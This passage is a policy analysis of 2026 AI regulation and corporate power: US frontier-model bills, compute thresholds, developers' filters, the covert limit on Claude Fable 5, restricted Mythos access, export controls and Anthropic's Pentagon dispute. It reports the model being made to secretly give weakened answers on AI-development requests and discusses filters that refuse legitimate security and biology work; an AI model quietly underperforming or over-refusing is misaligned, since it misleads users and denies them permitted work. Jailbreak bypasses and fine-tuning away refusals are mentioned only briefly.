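The first big attempt in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that borrowed heavily from the state laws. It would have required large developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check twice a year whether a company's safety measures were adequate. In return, it would have barred states from specifically regulating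 the development of AI models for three years. State laws on how people use AI would have stayed in force. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Two analyses of the draft disagree about whether its penalties were tougher than the states'. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, thought they were far tougher, because the draft allowed $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The Future of Privacy Forum thought they might be weaker, because the draft seemed to cap the daily total, while a state could penalise several violations on the same day. Which penalties were tougher probably depends on the case. A company that failed to publish its framework for a year could have owed up to $365 million under the draft. In California, that might count as a single violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

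After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors reworked the draft's sections on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors.

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and sorts developers into three tiers:

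- **Frontier developers**, whatever their size, publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it, and register with the government. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
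- **Very large frontier developers** must also have a licensed verification organisation judge whether their safety measures are good enough, at least every six months. The figures for this tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is injured, so the Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have qualified. It also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that calls for a new risk assessment. It excludes harmful information that people can already find, but only if they can find it outside an AI model, so a developer could not defend a release on the grounds that a rival's open model gives the same instructions.

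The biggest addition in the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Zweifel-Keegan had noted that the June draft gave no federal agency a veto over releases. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could lead to up to ten years in prison.

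Such an order would cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act with them. It would probably not bind someone who had downloaded the weights months earlier and worked alone.

The bill would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. This ban covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it no longer has a three-year limit.

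In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, worked on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, although the senators had not published a draft. The negotiators discussed a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

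Under such a duty, unlike under California's approach, a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still fall short. But the talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Anthropic proposed its own framework in June 2026, according to Quartz. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would need an independent evaluator, and the government could block or delay dangerous releases. Anthropic wanted state laws to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

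In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill may have been an opening bid in a negotiation, but it seems hard to reconcile with what the company had said in June.

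Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Four developers

Four invented developers make it easier to see whom the rules reach. All of them offer their models in the United States and Europe.

- **A large closed lab** trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It earns $20 billion a year, spends even more on AI, and sells access through its own service.
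- **A large open-weight lab** trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights under a free licence. It earns $1 billion a year, mostly from hosting, and has spent $4 billion on AI in three years.
- **A start-up** with $5 million in revenue downloads that open model, fine-tunes it with 10²⁰ operations and sells the result as a service.
- **A university** trains a research model with 5 × 10²³ operations and publishes the weights free of charge.

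| | Closed lab | Open-weight lab | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Framework, model reports, incident reports | The same | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois | The same, plus outside audits | The same, plus outside audits | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All duties, including those for systemic risk | The same; no open-source exemption | Nothing | Probably nothing; at most a copyright policy and a training-data summary |
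| EU product liability | Liable for defects | Liable if the release is commercial, as it probably is | Liable for defects in what it sells | Excluded if the release is non-commercial |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | All three tiers of duties | First two tiers | Probably nothing | Nothing |

The two large labs have nearly the same duties, and openness does not exempt a lab from them. The FRONTIER Act would treat the two differently, but only because one is bigger.

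The start-up's position in the United States is slightly uncertain because the laws don't make clear whose computing counts. California's total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A broad reading would add the open lab's 2 × 10²⁶ operations to the start-up's own and make the start-up a frontier developer, while a narrow reading would count only the start-up's own computing. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording, but the narrow reading seems more likely there because one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, told Ripon Advance that the bill would focus on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. Even under the broad reading, the start-up would only have to publish a model report and report incidents.

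Europe's rule is clearer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to make the original. The start-up uses hundreds of thousands of times less than that. It still has to follow other parts of the AI Act, such as the requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine.

The university avoids these duties mainly because its model is small. The AI Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and a free, non-commercial release may not count as placing a model on the market. If the university could afford to train a frontier model, California would treat it like any other developer that trains one, although it would face no fine without $500 million in revenue. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, exempted accredited universities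 engaged in academic research.

### What the thresholds miss

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until they test it. A common rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights in use at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 42 trillion tokens, comes out at about 10²⁶. That is beyond the budget of almost every university and small business, so the thresholds do spare them.

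The formula counts training operations, though, and developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same number. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024 that rivalled leading closed models of the time, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American one. If the open-weight lab in the table had trained that efficiently, it would have none of the American duties in its column, and in Europe it could use the open-source exemption.

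The EU partly addresses this problem by allowing exceptions to its threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is safe enough to leave out. The FRONTIER Act is more rigid. It requires officials to set thresholds that cover the models that pose catastrophic risks, taking better algorithms into account, but it only allows them to raise the thresholds. If better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, officials would need to lower the thresholds.

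Financial tests leave a different gap, because a well-funded lab can train a frontier model on investors' money long before it has many customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had spent $8 billion on AI but earned $40 million would not count as large, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue. Anthropic's June framework would have covered that developer, because meeting either test was enough.

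Modifications are the hardest case. Suppose the open lab's model has 800 billion weights, and the start-up fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens to summarise contracts. By the same formula, that takes about 10²⁰ operations, a two-millionth of the original training. Someone else could use the same amount of computing to train away the model's refusals to help with cyberattacks. The result might be far more dangerous than anything the university has built, although the university used 5,000 times as much computing. A threshold low enough to cover the attacker's modification would also cover the university's research model and the start-up's contract summariser.

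## What power does a company gain by enforcing safety?

The company that runs a closed model sets most of the rules for using it. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer still chooses which requests its model refuses and which customers get more help. The developer writes the rules, looks for violations, decides who has broken the rules and imposes the penalty. A state usually gives these jobs to different bodies so that they can check one another.

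### How a company polices its model

Enforcement starts with terms of use, which every customer has to accept. They forbid harmful uses such as cyberattacks, but they can also protect the business. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers from using its model Claude to develop competing models.

The company enforces these terms through the trained refusals, filters and account bans described earlier. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are separate, smaller AI systems that can block a doubtful request or pass it to a weaker model.

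A company can only look for patterns of abuse in conversations that it has kept. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would store all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* adds that Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if it flags a violation, and that Microsoft restricted the model internally because of the storage rule. The rule probably lost Anthropic some business, but it gave the company a record of what customers did with its best model. In September Anthropic offered businesses an alternative. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this protects customers as well as storing nothing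 would, while still letting it police misuse.

With tiered access, the company loosens the filters for people it has vetted. A hospital's security team might get help that the model refuses to give the public. This spares some legitimate users from refusals, but it requires vetting, which developers have so far mostly done themselves.

### Why filters refuse legitimate work

Hugging Face's investigators found that a filter often cannot distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company handles this uncertainty. Its filters block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attack programs, and ambiguous ones, such as searching software for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier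 model.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past the filters. A minor jailbreak may only unlock answers within the margin, which are unlikely to help an attacker.

To illustrate the downside of a wider margin, suppose a service receives a million requests about computer security, 1,000 of them from attackers.

| | Attackers' requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
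|---|---|---|
| Looser filter (blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 1% of the rest) | 900 | 9,990 |
| Stricter filter (blocks 99% and 5%) | 990 | 49,950 |

The stricter filter stops 90 more of the attackers' requests but refuses 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 444 for each extra attack request it stops. It is worth using if letting one attack request through does more than 444 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. That may well be true for attacks on hospitals but not for attempts to cheat in a video game. Engineering results can't settle how these harms compare, so whoever sets the filter has to decide for everyone who uses the model.

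At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts both justified and mistaken blocks, and it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biological or computer viruses. The filters would have affected biologists far more often, because Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

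Anthropic acknowledged that it made the filters so broad because it wanted to release the model soon, and more precise filters would have taken longer. Some of the mistaken refusals therefore resulted from the earlier launch, which also suited the company commercially. But waiting would have delayed access for users whose work never touched these subjects.

The margin grew again before Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 on 1 July. A US export-control order had taken the model offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The filter works in more than 99% of cases, but it also wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often.

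### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Users see a notice when Fable 5's security and biology filters redirect a request. The model also came with a restriction that Anthropic designed to be invisible.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement described filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The restriction on AI development appeared in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). If a user asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic might alter the text of the request, adjust the model's internal calculations, or attach a small set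 of extra weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers began to object within hours. By the next day Anthropic had given way. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologised. On 11 June it revised the system card to say that requests flagged as frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8, that users would be notified each time, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic had disclosed the original restriction in one passage of a 319-page document, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the restriction was not in the company's documentation.

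Anthropic had one reason for the limit and another for hiding it. In its *System Card* (2026), the company worries about speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but they would not deter the developers most willing to break them. Anthropic said it hid the limit because users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time (also reproduced in Willison, 2026). A hidden filter could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and could be released sooner.

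The critics thought the limit served Anthropic's own interests. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters for security and biology were consistent with the company's concerns. But he described the hidden limit as a tactic to entrench its market position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

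Howard's objection is hard to answer if the danger lies in the overall pace of AI development. But part of Anthropic's concern was that others would develop AI less safely, and a company that believes its own safeguards are better can consistently slow down others and not itself. However, its announcements describe no exception for developers with good safeguards. Anthropic planned to let vetted security teams and biologists past the relevant filters, but mentioned no such arrangement for AI researchers. The original version is also listed in the system card's table of contents as "competitive use safeguards". This may just be shorthand for the clause about competing models, but it is an awkward name for a measure that the company justified on safety grounds.

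In Anthropic's favour, it published the limit itself, which a company that only wanted to sabotage its rivals would have had little reason to do. The small share of traffic affected is weaker evidence, because the limit was meant to reach the customers building rival models. A company would build much the same filter whether it worried about rivals being reckless or about competition itself, so we can't tell from the filter which worry mattered more.

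The secrecy itself did harm, whatever the motive. Someone who sees a refusal can complain, rephrase the request or try another company's model, but a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Outsiders also cannot count a hidden filter's mistakes.

Anthropic apologised for hiding the restriction but kept it. The company says the filter is aimed narrowly at frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined it. If, as Anthropic explained, a visible filter has to be broader to withstand probing, then disclosing it means refusing more people who have done nothing wrong. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

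### Choosing who gets the strongest hacking tools

Anthropic and OpenAI made three other decisions in 2026 that raise similar problems. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. OpenAI offered stronger security tools to people who passed its checks. In December, the two companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but kept the details secret.

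| Decision | Who decided | Who was told | Who could appeal | How it served the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit on Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anyone who read the system card, but not users when it affected them | Nobody, in practice, while it was hidden | It hindered customers who were building rival models |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in talks with US officials | The public, in a detailed announcement | Organisations left out could lobby Anthropic | Paid use after free credits, and closer ties with large customers |
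| OpenAI's vetted access | OpenAI | The public knew of the programme, but OpenAI withheld the names of some testers | Applicants could only go back to OpenAI | It supported a line of business that OpenAI wanted to expand |
| Withheld cryptography findings | Anthropic and OpenAI, consulting the US government | The US government; the public learned only that weaknesses existed | There was no announced route | Little direct benefit, though it kept valuable methods from rivals |

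Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

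Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. Everyone else needed an invitation, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by WaveSpeedAI. Organisations then spent two months lobbying the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more. It selected organisations by whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and estimated that for most of those chosen, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but Anthropic chose the test and made the estimates. Even a military alliance depended on a private company's permission. NATO received access, as did the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited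 in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic was not entirely free to choose who could use its Mythos model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration opposed a plan to expand access to 120 companies. The Journal attributed the opposition to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was still discussing new participants with the government, according to a statement in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

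The programme had commercial costs and benefits for Anthropic. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and held its strongest model back from general sale for two months. After the free credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. The partners could also benefit. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, sell security products, and many of their smaller competitors had no access to the model.

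The programme probably improved security. Anthropic says its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. But it also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, and that other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months. Anthropic's power to choose who could defend themselves first was therefore temporary, though a few months can matter a lot to a hospital or water company with an unrepaired flaw.

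OpenAI relied more on applications than invitations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme if they passed verification checks. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals from its filters, although it still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company promised objective criteria and identity checks so that legitimate defenders of all sizes could qualify. A small firm is more likely to get access through such a system than through an invitation list, provided it can find out what it has to prove.

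OpenAI was more secretive at the top tier. In September, it announced that it would limit the hacking abilities of its model Astra to a small group of testers. It said the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. This interest is opposed to the one behind the Fable 5 limit, because a company that wants to sell security tools has a reason to let customers in and might be tempted to vet a large buyer too gently.

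Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Vetted access helps with both, because a company can earn money from a capability while showing governments that the public can't use it.

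Defenders whose legitimate security work is wrongly blocked by Anthropic's filters can sometimes have their case reconsidered. Anthropic invited them to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. In October it expanded the programme to three levels of access, including access to Mythos models, for customers on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. This is the closest thing to an appeal, but Anthropic makes the decision. None of the AI laws described earlier gives rejected applicants the right to appeal to an outside body, although Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

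### The withheld cryptography findings

With the cryptography findings, Anthropic and OpenAI controlled access to knowledge rather than to a model. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

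There is a strong case that Anthropic's secrecy is motivated by safety. Security researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. Anthropic's earlier conduct also suggests that it does not routinely hide such work. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to have become secretive when the danger became practical, as one would expect if its motive were safety.

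Secrecy is harder to manage when the flaw lies in mathematics that many organisations rely on. A software company can repair its own product before anyone publishes the flaw, but here everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them. Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms or said whether the attacks weaken them or break them completely. Without these details, dire speculation spread, including fears that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

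Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and their critical systems sooner. They know which algorithms are weak and can replace those first. A bank without that knowledge can follow the government's advice to replace everything quickly, but it cannot tell which systems most urgently need replacing.

A commercial motive is harder to see here than in the Fable 5 case. The companies' methods may be valuable, and in the same statement they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is also an argument against restricting their own work. Still, a company with no commercial interest would obviously have chosen secrecy too. But outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Researchers were able to force Anthropic to change the Fable 5 limit in a day because Anthropic had described it in the system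 card. They can't yet judge whether the companies have withheld too much about the cryptography, because the companies have withheld the evidence they would need.

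## When a company does not have the last word, does the government?

Governments can overrule AI companies or punish them for refusing to comply. In March 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, and in June it forced the company to take its newest models offline. Both cases matter for decentralisation because moving power from a company to a government does not spread it more widely.

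### From a voluntary scheme to a compulsory order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order created a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. It also provided for a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed this approach.

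Ten days later, on 12 June, the government turned to compulsion. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The letter covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had launched alongside Fable 5 for selected partners only. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model, including people inside the United States and its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

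Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. According to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

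Mayer Brown thinks that fear had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for a licence rule that covers every foreigner in every country. The department had also advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export unless the technology or source code itself is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

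If the answers that a closed model sends abroad count as exports, the government can decide which foreigners use any model that an American company hosts, not just Anthropic's. The government has far less control over a model that people abroad have already downloaded.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government acted after it learned of the Amazon researchers' report. Fable 5 had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, Fable 5 added almost no risk, because foreign attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

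Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. It also reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else might get past the filters, since Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind them.

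Nobody had an agreed scale for settling the argument. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these, based on Anthropic's evidence. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have had to say where they disagreed.

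The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. For a few days, selected American organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 again while nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This made some sense, because vetting users can take the place of filters. But officials now had to approve the users of Anthropic's strongest hacking tool, whereas Anthropic had chosen them itself in April.

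On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then trained a new filter against the bypass. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are voluntary, like most of those described earlier, but a company that has just had its best product switched off may not feel free to break them.

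### Was the process fair?

The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to separate foreign users from American ones, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost access to it without warning. A real emergency can justify giving no notice, but the lack of notice makes a prompt explanation afterwards more important.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis when it acted, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time. The public had to rely on Anthropic's account and press reports. Even Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

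Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the officials who had stopped them. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, which leaves narrower grounds for a lawsuit. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

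There is also a question of equal treatment, because only Anthropic received such an order, even though rival models could apparently do the same things. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. A more innocent explanation is that officials started with the most capable model. They also put some pressure on other companies. On 26 June, a rival announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An informal request is even harder to examine or appeal against than a secret letter.

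The process was therefore weak on all four counts. Anthropic had at least disclosed its hidden limit on Fable 5 in a public document, and customers who disliked the limit could go to a competitor, while American companies have no alternative to the Commerce Department.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Publishing a control that applies to every developer could bring the process closer to that standard. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could do this under its existing rules, once it knows which technical features concern it.

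Uncertainty about the next order may also change what customers buy. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the government could pull a model with little notice, and suggested that one alternative was open models they could own. If many businesses took that advice, an order meant to control a capability would push them towards models that no government can recall.

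### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding.

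In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

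Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military and the second that the military can't do without it.

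Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the move was unprecedented, and Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in lost business.

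Anthropic had less control over Claude on the Pentagon's systems than it has over its public service. It could not read the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down, so its two limits were only clauses in a contract. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the four-page justification for the designation, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In the California case, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this. It argued instead that it could not trust the company, and that future versions of Claude might contain hidden changes.

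### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California in August. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the appeals court's decision in detail.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
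|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
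| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was so urgent | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The court upheld the designation |

The two laws define risk differently, so the courts could reach opposite results without contradicting each other on that point. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. There was evidence that Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, but the D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Lin's reply to that concern was that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. Testing helps, but it can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

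The judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts, and on complaints in Michael's memo about Anthropic's statements to the press. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, which said the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That seems an unlikely thing to write to a company he believed might sabotage the military. On the other hand, Anthropic had long criticised the government's views on AI, but Hegseth acted only when the company refused his terms.

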